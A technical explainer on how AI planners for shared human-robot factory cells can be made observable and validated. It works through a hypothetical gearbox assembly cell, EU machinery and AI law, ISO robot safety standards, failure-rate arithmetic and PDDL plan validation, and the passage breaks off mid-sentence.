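# Observing and Validating AI-Planned Actions on the Factory Floor

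## How AI plans factory work, and what observing and validating it means

AI planning in manufacturing is the use of software to decide which operations a machine carries out, in what order and along what path. For most of the history of industrial robots, engineers made these decisions in advance and wrote them into a program, which the robot repeated behind a fence. A planner, software that works out the sequence or path itself, may produce a different plan tomorrow than it did today. If people work within the machine's reach, they need a way to tell what it is about to do, and their employer needs evidence that it will not hurt them.

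Robot arms that share a workspace with people, often called cobots, are not new, but *Towards safe human robot collaboration* (Hanna, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2020) observed that most did simple handling work, like traditional robots without the fence. Two slogans describe more ambitious goals for factories. Industry 4.0, which its promoters presented at the Hannover trade fair in 2011, aims to make factories more productive through networked sensors, cloud computing, AI and digital twins (simulations kept in step with data from the real machine). Industry 5.0, which the European Commission endorsed in 2021, puts workers' well-being at the centre of production, according to *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022).

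### A gearbox cell

Suppose one worker and one robot arm assemble a gearbox at the same bench. The arm sets the housing into a fixture. Either the worker or the arm can insert the two shafts, each with its gears and bearings already on it, into the housing. The worker lays a seal on the rim. The arm lowers the cover, the worker starts six bolts by hand, and the arm tightens them with a powered nutrunner. A planner decides who does which step and in what order.

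The arm moves at up to 1.0 m/s. Its control takes 0.1 s to react to a signal, and the arm then brakes to a stop in 0.3 s. At full speed it therefore travels 10 cm before it begins to slow down, and another 15 cm while braking if it slows evenly.

Although the cell is invented, its job is ordinary. Hanna and colleagues, from Volvo's truck division and two Swedish universities, redesigned an engine station to work in a similar way. A robot helps the worker lift a heavy metal frame onto the engine, the worker puts in the bolts, and the robot tightens them.

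### Four levels of decision

Four kinds of decision determine what the arm does at any moment, and they run on very different clocks.

The *production schedule* fixes which orders go to which station and when, over hours or days. In the gearbox cell, it might put forty small gearboxes before the large ones because the large shafts don't arrive until noon. The textbook version is the job-shop problem, in which each job is a chain of operations that need particular machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Search has long been the standard tool. Branch and bound, for example, divides the possible schedules into groups and discards a whole group once a calculation shows that none of its schedules can beat the best one found so far. Newer methods use machine learning. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026)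 applies reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to choosing which simple scheduling rule to use next. *DScheLLM* (2026) describes how Abgaryan and colleagues trained a language model on a large set of solved examples until it could write out a schedule directly from the problem. A bad schedule mostly costs money, but it can also rush workers, who may then reach past a moving tool.

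Below it comes the *task plan*, the sequence of steps for one job, with who does each and when. A classical form is the AND/OR graph, which *Flexible Human-Robot Cooperation Models for Assisted Shop-floor Tasks* (Darvish, Wanderlingh and colleagues, 2017) uses in a system called FlexHRC. Each node is a state of the assembly, and it becomes feasible once all the states behind at least one of the arcs leading to it are complete. For example, "cover on" becomes feasible when both shafts and the seal are in. Before work starts, the software generates and scores every permitted route through the graph, and the robot then proposes the one with the best score. The worker doesn't have to follow the suggestion. If they do something else, the system recognises the gesture using a wrist sensor, and the planner continues along another route.

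Language models can build task plans from instructions in ordinary words. *IMR-LLM* (2026) takes such an instruction and a description of the robots, machines and workpieces. It produces a list of operations, assigns robots to them and orders them, then generates a program for carrying out each one. This is far less work than drawing a graph by hand, but fluent text can describe an impossible action. In their survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2025) warn that plans made only in language often violate geometric, joint and contact limits, and that program code from a language model may contain invalid operations or unsafe sequences. For example, a model could propose the reasonable-sounding step "insert the output shaft from above" in a cell where the arm cannot reach above the housing.

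The *motion plan* is the path and speed by which the arm carries out one step. Search is again the dominant approach. A common method grows one tree of collision-free poses from the start and another from the goal until the two meet. Song and colleagues also describe hybrids such as VoxPoser, in which a language model turns the instruction into a three-dimensional map of where the gripper should and should not go, and a conventional optimiser then finds the path. Learned policies, which are networks trained by imitation or by reward, can produce the movement directly.

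At the lowest level, *motor control* turns the path into motor currents, many times a second. Ordinary feedback control still handles most of this work. It can also avoid some obstacles. For example, the controller in FlexHRC steers around an obstacle without needing a new path.

Vision-language-action models cut across this arrangement. Such a model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Song and colleagues write its job as

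A_action = f(o, l | A_plan),

where o stands for the observations, l for the instruction and A_plan for a task plan, and they note that the plan is optional. That small word matters a great deal for anyone who wants to check the machine. With a plan present, an engineer can read the sequence before the arm moves. Without one, no sequence exists to read, only the next stretch of movement.

Many systems therefore keep two layers. *ROSA* (2026), a system for running such models in robot factories, pairs a fast action model with a slower planner that runs once for every several or several dozen calls of the fast model. It also allows for a third model that checks about once a second whether the scene is safe. The arm in the gearbox cell can travel a metre between checks, so this model may notice a spanner left in the housing but is too slow to be relied on to stop the arm before it reaches a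 hand. *ROSA* places it alongside the robot's own low-level safety mechanisms. Running the planning software on remote servers adds further delay, and *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (Bezerra, Tadokoro and Ohno, 2026) lists network delay among the main obstacles to doing so.

Information also has to pass from the motor controller back to the planner. If the shaft slips in the gripper, the controller detects it first, and a planner that receives no report will continue as though the shaft were in place. *Human Centric General Physical Intelligence for Agile Manufacturing Automation* (2025) lists this two-way link as a task for future research, which suggests that it shouldn't be taken for granted. *ROSA* adds that existing action models typically predict movements without verifying that the task is complete.

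### Two meanings of observability

Engineers use the word in two senses, and a shared workspace needs both.

In control theory, a system is observable if its internal state can be inferred from its outputs over time. A linear system with n state variables, whose state x changes as x′ = Ax and whose sensors measure y = Cx, is observable exactly when the matrix that stacks C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. For example, the state of an arm sliding along a rail is its position and speed. A position sensor is enough to infer both, because the change in position gives the speed. With only a speed sensor, the arm's position can't be inferred because its starting point is unknown.

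The same thing can happen with plans. Suppose two task plans for the gearbox are the same up to the seal, after which the arm either fetches the cover or waits for the worker to insert a shaft. A worker who watches only the arm cannot tell them apart until the arm moves, which is rather late. A screen that shows the next two steps adds an output that makes the plan observable earlier.

Software engineers use a more practical definition, in which a system is observable if its records let someone reconstruct what happened and why. If the arm halts over the third bolt, a log entry reading "protective stop, 10:42" shows that it halted. To find out why, an engineer needs the plan that was in force, the sensor reading that triggered the stop and the planner's reason for sending the arm there, all timestamped by the same clock. For the gearbox cell, then, observability means how well people or other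 software can use what the system shows and records to tell what it is doing, what it will do next and why.

A worker who does not know the machine's state can be injured as a direct result. Hanna and colleagues listed five hazards for their engine station, and two are of this kind. In one, the worker does not know the robot's state and steps into its way. In the other, the robot stops after failing to pick up a tool, the worker reaches in to help without signalling, and the robot starts again.

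### Verification and validation

*Verification* checks that a plan or system meets its written specification. *Validation* checks that it is fit and safe for its real use, which includes checking whether the specification was right.

Suppose the gearbox job has three written rules: the cover goes on after the shafts and the seal, the arm tightens only bolts that the worker has already started, and the whole job takes at most two minutes. To save time, the planner has the arm tighten each bolt as soon as the worker has started it and moved on to the next, so the arm follows one bolt behind the worker around the cover.

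This plan passes verification because each bolt is started before it is tightened, the parts are in the correct order, and the job takes under two minutes. It fails validation because the worker's fingers are a few centimetres from a turning nutrunner for most of the bolting, and no rule mentioned fingers. Hanna and colleagues found the same danger in their own station, where the robot's tool can squeeze the worker's hands during bolting. Adding a rule that the arm must not tighten while a hand is at the cover makes the plan correctly fail verification too.

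More proof would not have helped here. A flawless check against the three original rules would have returned the same wrong comfort every time.

### Hazards, safety functions and shared space

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as the turning nutrunner. *Risk* combines the severity of that harm with its probability, which depends on how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. The general machinery standard, ISO 12100, gives first priority to designing the hazard out, then to guarding against it, and last to warnings and training.

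A *safety function* is a machine function that prevents or reduces harm, such as stopping when a person comes too close. It usually brings the machine to a *safe state*, one that does no harm in the circumstances. Standing still is often safe, but not if the arm has pinned someone's wrist against the housing. Safety functions can fail, so the standard ISO 13849 grades their reliability with a *performance level* from a to e. Level d, the second highest, means on average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Hanna and colleagues arrived at level d for the engine station because a serious injury was possible and workers were exposed for long periods, although they could avoid the harm under some conditions.

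The grade applies to the function, not to the quality of the plan. A level d stop function will halt the arm reliably even if the planner keeps sending the arm to the wrong place.

ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of the international standard for robot cells (ISO 10218-2), provides for three ways of sharing a workspace.

- *Hand guiding*: the worker steers the arm through a device held in the hand, for instance to bring the heavy cover over the housing.
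- *Speed and separation monitoring*: sensors track the worker, and the arm slows or stops so that it comes to rest before contact. The 25 cm that the arm needs for stopping enter this calculation, as does the worker's own movement; the formula belongs with the mathematics of safe motion.
- *Power and force limiting*: contact may happen, but its force and pressure stay below set limits. Smooth surfaces and force sensors make this feasible for the arm. They do little about a sharp or spinning tool at the end of it.

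Older texts list four types of collaboration. ISO's 2016 specification, *Robots and robotic devices*, also included the monitored stop, in which the robot stands still while a person is in the area. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, the new edition absorbed that specification and kept the other three types, but it now lists monitored standstill as a safety function.

With separation monitoring switched on, the overlapping bolting plan would probably injure nobody. But the arm would stop each time it approached the worker's hand, the job would overrun, and someone would look for a way to turn the sensor off. A plan's fitness for use is therefore hard to separate from its safety. Hanna and colleagues similarly concluded on paper that the available safety functions could reduce most of their risks, but that low speeds, protective zones and stops that need a manual reset would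 make the station very inefficient.

### Why a planner unsettles established practice

The usual procedure depends on someone being able to observe the machine's behaviour before people start working next to it. An engineer assesses the risks, installs safeguards, runs the program, takes measurements, and signs off. The program normally stays the same afterwards, so the test remains valid. If the program changes, the engineer checks the machine's behaviour again.

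The gearbox job shows how quickly that becomes impractical. The seal and the two shafts can go in in any order, which gives six sequences, and either the worker or the arm can insert each shaft, which makes 24. If the six bolts follow a fixed order round the cover, and the only rule is that each bolt must be started before it is tightened, there are 132 ways to interleave starting and tightening. That makes 3,168 plans for a job of seven steps. Trying each plan once with a real worker, at two minutes each, would take more than a hundred hours, and a new gearbox variant would mean starting over. A commissioning engineer will try only a handful, so when a shaft is missing, the planner may choose a plan that nobody has seen.

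Working safety functions stop the arm for a hand whichever bolt it is heading for, so engineers let the planner choose any sequence of actions within a *validated envelope*: the tasks, space, speeds, loads and tools for which they have shown the machine to be safe. But the sequence can change the conditions the envelope depends on. The 0.3 s braking time holds for the load and posture in which it was measured. If the planner has the arm carry the heavy cover at full stretch, the arm may need longer to stop, in which case the safe distance is wrong. A change of order also changes what the worker expects, which braking tests do not cover. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists the completeness and correctness of such boundaries among the main challenges for autonomous robots.

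The foreword to the 2025 standard shifts the emphasis from the robot system to the robot application, which includes the task program. When a planner writes the task program, each new plan arguably changes the application that somebody validated. The legal requirements that follow from such a change are a separate question.

Proposals for dealing with this differ in how much they rely on software and how much on people. FlexHRC generates all its routes in advance, so software, at least, can examine every one, but a language model does not produce such a list. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) proposes calculating hazard indicators so that the assessment does not rest on expert judgement alone. Hanna and colleagues want systems to adapt without a fresh validation after every change. They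 call for a new mode of collaboration in which worker and robot agree on the plan and consult each other before departing from it. They base their argument on a risk assessment of a station design, with no trial of the new mode. It also relies heavily on a well-trained worker who never acts without consulting the system, an assumption that fails when someone reaches in to free a stuck tool without consulting it.

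### Kinds of evidence

No single test covers all this. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examined one task, a robot handing an object to a person, in three ways. A model checker explored every possible run of a simplified model that left out most of the physics. A simulator ran the robot's real code with more realistic motion, but only in a sample of situations. Experiments with the actual robot were the most realistic but the fewest in number. When the results disagreed, the researchers corrected a model or the wording of a requirement until all three agreed.

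That trade-off between coverage and realism still applies to newer planners. Agreement between methods is useful, but in this design all three started from the same written requirements, so they can all miss a hazard that nobody wrote down. The experiment with a person is the most likely to reveal such a hazard. The table extends the comparison to other kinds of evidence relevant to a cell like the gearbox one.

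| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal conformity | Does the cell meet the duties and standards that apply to it? | Whether those rules foresaw a planner that changes the sequence |
| Logical proof | Does every plan in the model obey the written rules? | Whether the model resembles the cell, and whether a rule is missing |
| Simulation | How does the planner behave over thousands of varied runs? | Situations outside the sample; friction, slipping and human oddity |
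| Physical measurement | How far does this arm travel before it stops, and how hard does it press? | Other loads, tools and postures |
| Experiments with workers | Can people tell what the arm will do next, and do they catch a bad plan? | Their behaviour after months of routine |
| Runtime monitors and records | Is the machine keeping to its rules now, and what led to the last stop? | Dangers for which nobody wrote a rule or fitted a sensor |
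| Deployment and accident records | What has gone wrong in real factories? | Near misses that nobody reported, and planners too new to have a history |

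## What law and safety standards require as proof

In Europe, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, determines whether a factory must assess the gearbox cell again when it has a new plan. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which can be a company that builds a machine for its own use. A factory that buys an arm, a fixture and a planner and joins them into a cell is therefore the manufacturer of that cell. It must assess the risks, reduce them, and declare that the cell meets the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III.

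A later physical or digital change to a machine counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protective measures necessary. Those measures must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

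If the original assessment covered all 3,168 plans for the gearbox, changing the order in which the shafts and seal are fitted is not a modification. A later update would probably count as a modification if it let the planner also send the arm to the worker's side of the bench, so that the cell needed another scanner wired into its stop circuit. The law therefore requires the manufacturer to consider in advance what the planner might do, but not to carry out a new assessment for every plan. For machines whose behaviour evolves, Annex III explicitly requires the risk assessment to include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution.

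### Duties for autonomous machines

Several requirements apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation's list of definitions does not include that phrase. A planner that keeps learning from each shift easily fits that description. A planner that searches the same graph every day with the same scoring rule arguably doesn't evolve, even though its plans vary. A language model is harder to classify when its weights are fixed, because nobody could list its outputs in advance. A cautious manufacturer would apply the requirements to all three.

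Point 1.1.6(g) of Annex III comes closest to a legal duty of observability. It requires such a machine, where relevant, to respond appropriately to people and to communicate its planned actions (such as "what it is going to do and ...") to operators in a way they can understand. In the gearbox cell, a screen might show that the arm will tighten bolt 3 next because the worker has moved on to bolt 4.

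The point belongs to a list of ergonomic principles for reducing discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it sets no minimum warning time and no test of whether workers understand the message. A screen might well comply even if it announces the next step just as the arm starts moving, or gives a fluent reason unrelated to how the planner chose that step. The list also includes avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so manufacturers can't simply make workers responsible for watching the screen all day.

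Section 1.2.1, on control systems, is firmer. The control system of an autonomous machine must not cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. For the gearbox cell, the movement space is easy to define as a volume above the bench, which the robot's safety controller can enforce whatever the planner requests, but the task is harder to define. Confining the robot to its task and movement space would not alone prevent the overlapping bolting plan, because the robot stays within both even when the nutrunner is one bolt behind the worker's fingers.

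The section also limits what a machine may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation. For example, the planner may learn which bolting order is faster, but it may not learn to reduce a safety distance to save time.

After a stop, a machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention only if this creates no hazardous situation. This rule applies to restarting after a failed grasp, which Hanna and colleagues listed as a hazard.

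### One-year and five-year records

Annex III requires three kinds of record that matter for a planner. This section covers which decisions those records must include, and how to build the logs is a topic for runtime monitoring.

| Required record | How long it must last | Does it cover the gearbox planner? |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, in autonomous machines | One year after collection | Only if the planner performs a safety function |
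| Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine enters the market or service | Five years after the upload | A new planner version counts only if the planner is safety software |
| Evidence of interventions in the installed software, or changes to it or its configuration | No period given | Yes, but only the change to the software and not the plans it produces |

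Suppose the arm approaches the worker's hand at the third bolt and the separation monitoring stops it. The one-year record has to show how the monitoring software reached its decision, presumably including the measured distance and the stop command. It doesn't have to show why the planner sent the arm there while the worker was still at the cover. A factory could therefore comply fully and still have the uninformative log entry from the earlier example, which recorded a protective stop at 10:42.

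The planner's decisions belong in the record if the manufacturer relies on the planner to protect people. For example, if the risk assessment counts the rule "do not tighten while a hand is at the cover" as a protective measure, and the planner enforces that rule, then the planner performs a safety function. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the planner out of the safety case. Doing so is often good engineering, but it leaves the planner's choices unrecorded unless someone logs them anyway.

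The one-year and five-year records are kept only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses do not give workers or safety representatives a right to see the records.

### Safety functions that learn

The Machinery Regulation is much stricter about machine learning inside a safety function. Part A of its Annex I lists six categories of products that an outside body must assess, and two of them concern machine learning. One covers safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other covers machines with a built-in system of this kind that has not been sold separately. In that case, the outside body assesses only the system, not the whole machine.

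Suppose the cell uses a camera whose neural network recognises hands and triggers the stop. If the network keeps learning after installation, the camera clearly falls under Part A. If its maker trained it once and then froze it, it is again unclear whether "self-evolving" applies. An ordinary laser scanner that detects people falls under Part B, which has different assessment procedures. The planner falls under neither part, however much it learns, as long as it performs no safety function.

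The regulation also gives criteria for adding products to Part A. A product must present a serious inherent risk, and at least one other condition must hold, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology. Both of these example conditions plausibly hold for learned safety functions today.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Until this summer, those requirements were due to apply directly to machinery with AI in it, alongside the machinery rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products in Section B, and the technical requirements come through the law for each product.

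The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The change for machinery came late in the negotiations and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation.

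The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, training data, logging, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in other products also begin to apply.

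For about eighteen months from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will probably apply without these additions. EUROGIP stresses that the existing health and safety requirements apply in full during that time. Once standards under the AI Act are available, manufacturers can also use them to support a presumption that their high-risk AI conforms. The level of protection under the new arrangement depends on delegated acts that the Commission has not yet adopted.

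### Is the gearbox planner a safety component?

The delegated acts will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Whether the planner is high-risk depends first on whether it is a "safety component", a term the Omnibus redefined. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

Judged by its purpose, the planner is not a safety component, because its provider intends it to get the gearbox assembled within two minutes. A new Article 6(1a) confirms that AI used solely for certain purposes, including the non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation, is not a safety component.

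Article 6(1b) overrides that exemption for any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. So whether the planner is exempt depends on what happens when it makes a mistake, and the answer varies with the mistake.

If the planner schedules the cover before the seal, the gearbox leaks and nobody is hurt. If it sends the nutrunner towards a bolt under the worker's hand, the separation monitoring should stop the arm before contact. Whether this second mistake "would endanger" anyone depends on whether one counts the monitoring. If one doesn't, almost every planner for a powerful arm would be a safety component, and Article 6(1a) would exempt little in robotics. That would conflict with the purpose of the recital on the new definition, which is to keep the high-risk category from spreading too far. Counting the safeguards therefore seems the better reading, though the text doesn't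 settle the matter.

The heavy cover carried at full stretch is different because the arm takes longer to brake and can hit the worker even when the monitoring works as designed. The planner's mistake then endangers someone even with all the safeguards in place, so the planner qualifies. If the robot's controller refused that combination of load, posture and speed, the planner would not qualify.

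In practice, a manufacturer who wants to keep the planner outside the definition has to show that the safety functions hold for every plan the planner can produce. This is the validated envelope described in the first section, and here it has legal consequences.

A planner that meets the AI Act's first condition may still not be high-risk, because the Act also requires that the product need third-party assessment. For learning systems, Part A requires that assessment only if they perform a safety function, and a planner that can merely cause danger does not perform one. The position is less clear if the cell also contains a self-evolving camera that detects hands, since the machine then needs third-party assessment for the camera. That assessment covers only the camera, so it would be odd if it made the planner high-risk too, but a lawyer could argue that it does.

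The rules will likely be stricter for AI that protects the worker than for AI that decides where the arm goes. The protective AI must undergo outside assessment and, from 2028, meet a substantial set of new requirements. The AI that directs the arm may have to meet only the general machinery rules, even though its bad decisions are what make the protective system step in.

### The robot standards

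The regulation sets aims, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. If the EU has formally listed a standard for a requirement, a manufacturer who follows the standard is legally presumed to meet that requirement. Standards are voluntary in principle, but customers often insist on them.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, it now divides robots into Class I and Class II, sets functional safety requirements by class, and includes a test of the maximum force each Class I arm can exert. The revision also adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety and incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification on collaborative applications.

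Part 2 covers the application, which consists of the robot and its tool, workpieces, surroundings and task. As ISO explains, Part 1 treats the robot as partly completed machinery. The factory has fitted the arm with a nutrunner, so a certificate for the arm alone does not show whether the gearbox cell is safe.

The integrator, the company or department that builds the cell, is responsible for the application and must validate its protective measures. Methods include inspection, practical tests, measurement and software review, none of which requires trying every plan. The integrator can test whether the arm stops when a hand approaches from several directions while the arm moves at full speed, in its worst posture, carrying the heaviest part. If the arm passes, milder cases should be safe too, provided the integrator chose the worst case correctly and the planner can't produce a worse one.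 The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse under specified conditions, so the integrator should test what happens when somebody reaches in after a failed grasp.

The United States adopts ISO 10218 as the national standard R15.06. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new American and Canadian versions were under way in February of that year and were expected to be published before the end of the year.

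Part 2 does not cover the hazards that arise when an arm travels on a mobile platform. Robots that have to balance raise a further problem. Cutting the power is a common way to bring a fixed arm to a safe state, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on the person beside it. The ISO 25785-1 project addresses industrial mobile robots that balance, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, said in ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that ISO had approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, aiming to publish in about May 2028. Until then, a manufacturer who wants to put a humanoid at the gearbox bench has to work out a safe state without a dedicated standard.

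### Failure rates and learned software

Each performance level in ISO 13849 corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures. For level d, the range is from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ per hour.

A designer can estimate the rate of dangerous failures by adding the rates for each part of the chain. Suppose the scanner in the gearbox cell contributes 3 × 10⁻⁷, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the arm's stopping circuit 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within level d. If the cell runs 4,000 hours a year, that is about one dangerous failure every 400 years. The level also depends on whether a second channel takes over when one fails, how many faults the system detects by itself, and whether a single cause could disable both channels. For conventional software, the standard sets requirements for specification, coding and testing but assigns no failure rate.

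A neural network fits this scheme poorly because it can miss a hand even when no part has failed. Suppose the worker reaches into the arm's area 30 times an hour and a camera network misses one reach in 10,000, a good rate for many uses of computer vision. The network would then miss 0.003 reaches an hour, which is 3,000 times the upper limit for level d. Even if the arm were moving towards the hand in only one miss out of a hundred, the rate of dangerous misses would still be 30 times the limit. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap, because the standard's rate was never meant for recognition errors.

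It is hard to close the gap by testing the network. At 30 reaches an hour, if every miss is dangerous, the network must miss fewer than one reach in 30 million to stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 90 million independent reaches without a single miss, which would take three million hours. A learned detector therefore usually needs a second, different sensor beside it before anyone can rely on it for safety.

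Standards bodies have started to address the problem. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes three ways to combine AI with safety functions, and each has a counterpart in the gearbox cell.

- AI can work inside the safety function, like the camera network that recognises a hand and triggers the stop.
- A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls. Here a laser scanner stops the arm whatever the planner wants.
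- Engineers can use AI to design a safety function, for instance by having a language model draft the controller's code, which they then check.

TR 5469 provides information but no requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. Part 1 will set requirements for these same uses and cover AI for verifying safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Part 2 will offer guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026, and drafts at that stage can still change a good deal. A manufacturer designing a learned safety function for January 2027 will probably have to argue much of the case from first principles.

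### Inside or outside the safety function

Engineers disagree about whether AI should perform safety functions at all. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an article in the workplace safety trade magazine EHS Today, argues that AI can improve navigation and routing, but that safety has to remain separate because AI can behave unpredictably in unusual situations. The arithmetic above supports this. A scanner that stops the arm for any object within a set distance doesn't need to identify the object, so a strange glove or an odd posture is much less likely to make it fail.

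Such a scanner cannot tell a hand from a gearbox cover, so it stops the arm for both, which happens often in close assembly work. A camera that uses AI to recognise hands could let the arm keep working beside a housing and stop only for the worker. Regulators have not ruled this out. Part A of Annex I sets up a route to approval for such systems, and DIN says TR 5469 is meant to help developers apply AI appropriately as part of safety functions. The discussion of measurements on real machines covers which detection products have earned certification.

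A middle course is to let AI add slowdowns and stops but never prevent them. In the gearbox cell, the scanner would still be able to stop the arm, and the camera network could only slow or stop it earlier. If the network missed a hand, the worker would still have the scanner's protection, and a false alarm would delay work by a few seconds. The drawback is that the camera can't do what made it attractive, which was to reduce the frequent stops. Keeping safety functions outside the planner still looks like the better choice when nobody has tested its sequences one by one, because the proof then doesn't depend on predicting what the planner will do.

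Cybersecurity agencies have taken a similar position on language models. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is joint guidance published in December 2025 by nine agencies in seven countries, led by the American and Australian agencies. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The agencies warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can fabricate plausible but false information. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

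The guidance is voluntary and written for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, so it does not bind a gearbox factory, but much of it is still applicable there. The agencies recommend testing AI outside production first, keeping conventional automation or manual control available as a fallback, and logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. The logging recommendation would cover the planner's choices, which the Machinery Regulation's one-year rule does not necessarily cover.

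The same document can be read as leaving room for AI-based safety systems, but the builder of a small network that recognises hands, for example, still has to show how often it misses one. The document's strongest warning is about language models, and such a network is different and much narrower. CISA and its partners also mention that some modern controllers run small trained models for tasks that include maintaining a known safe state. But they caution that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that such settings require, and using a narrower model doesn't provide the missing evidence.

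The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. In the gearbox cell, the worker can read and approve the task plan before the arm moves, but can't do the same for each movement. The arm needs only 0.4 s to react and stop, by which time a worker who has just noticed it coming too close will barely have begun to reach for the button.

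## Logical checks of a task plan before it runs

Before the arm moves, the worker at the gearbox bench can read the task plan, and software can check it against written rules. This logical check either accepts the plan or identifies the step that breaks a rule. It needs no robot or volunteer, so a factory can run it on every new plan. The plan must be in a language with an exact meaning, because an instruction like "set the housing down once the fixture is ready" doesn't define "ready".

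### Writing the plan in PDDL

The standard planning language is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released in 1998. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes a later version, made for a 2002 planning competition, that added durations and better support for numbers.

A PDDL description consists of a *domain* and a *problem*. The domain lists the types of object, the facts that can hold about them, and the actions that change those facts. The problem lists the objects present, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. The factory can keep one domain for all its gearboxes and write a new problem for each variant.

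Suppose the worker now has to wipe metal chips out of the fixture before the housing goes in. An engineer might first write the two actions as follows, where "clear" means no hand is in the fixture and "clean" means no chips are in it.

```
(:durative-action lower-housing
  :parameters (?a - arm ?h - housing ?f - fixture)
  :duration (= ?duration 4)
  :condition (and (at start (holding ?a ?h))
                  (at start (clear ?f))
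                  (at end (clear ?f))
                  (at end (clean ?f)))
  :effect (and (at end (in ?h ?f))
               (at end (not (holding ?a ?h)))))

(:durative-action wipe-fixture
  :parameters (?w - worker ?f - fixture)
  :duration (= ?duration 2)
  :condition (at start (clear ?f))
  :effect (and (at start (not (clear ?f)))
               (at end (clear ?f))
               (at end (clean ?f))))
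```

A planner that tries to save time could return this plan, with start times on the left and durations in brackets, both in seconds:

```
1.0: (lower-housing arm housing fixture) [4.0]
2.0: (wipe-fixture worker fixture) [2.0]
```

The housing lands in a clean, empty fixture at 5 s and every written condition holds, but the worker's hand is under the housing from 2 s to 4 s.

### What a validator does

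A plan validator such as VAL simulates the plan on paper. Under Fox and Long's definitions, the work goes as follows.

1. The validator fills in the actual objects and confirms that each action exists in the domain.
2. It splits every action into a start event and an end event. Here the events fall at 1, 2, 4 and 5 s.
3. At each event, it tests the conditions against the set of facts s that held just before. If they hold, it deletes the facts that the event makes false and adds the ones that it makes true, which gives the new set s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add.
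4. Some conditions must hold throughout an action, and PDDL marks these "over all". The validator tests them midway between each pair of neighbouring events while the action lasts.
5. After the last event, it tests whether the goal holds.

The dangerous plan passes because the engineer required a clear fixture only at the start and end of the descent. Adding the line `(over all (clear ?f))` to the lowering action makes the validator also check that the fixture is clear at 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 s, and the plan fails at 3.0 s. These three checks cover the whole descent because facts change only at events.

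Actions that touch the same fact at the same instant need a separate test. Suppose the planner starts both actions at 1.0 s. The fixture is clear just before that, so each action's start conditions hold when taken alone. But the lowering relies on "clear" at the very moment when the wiping makes it false. Fox and Long rule this out with a principle they call "no moving targets". Two events a and b may coincide only if

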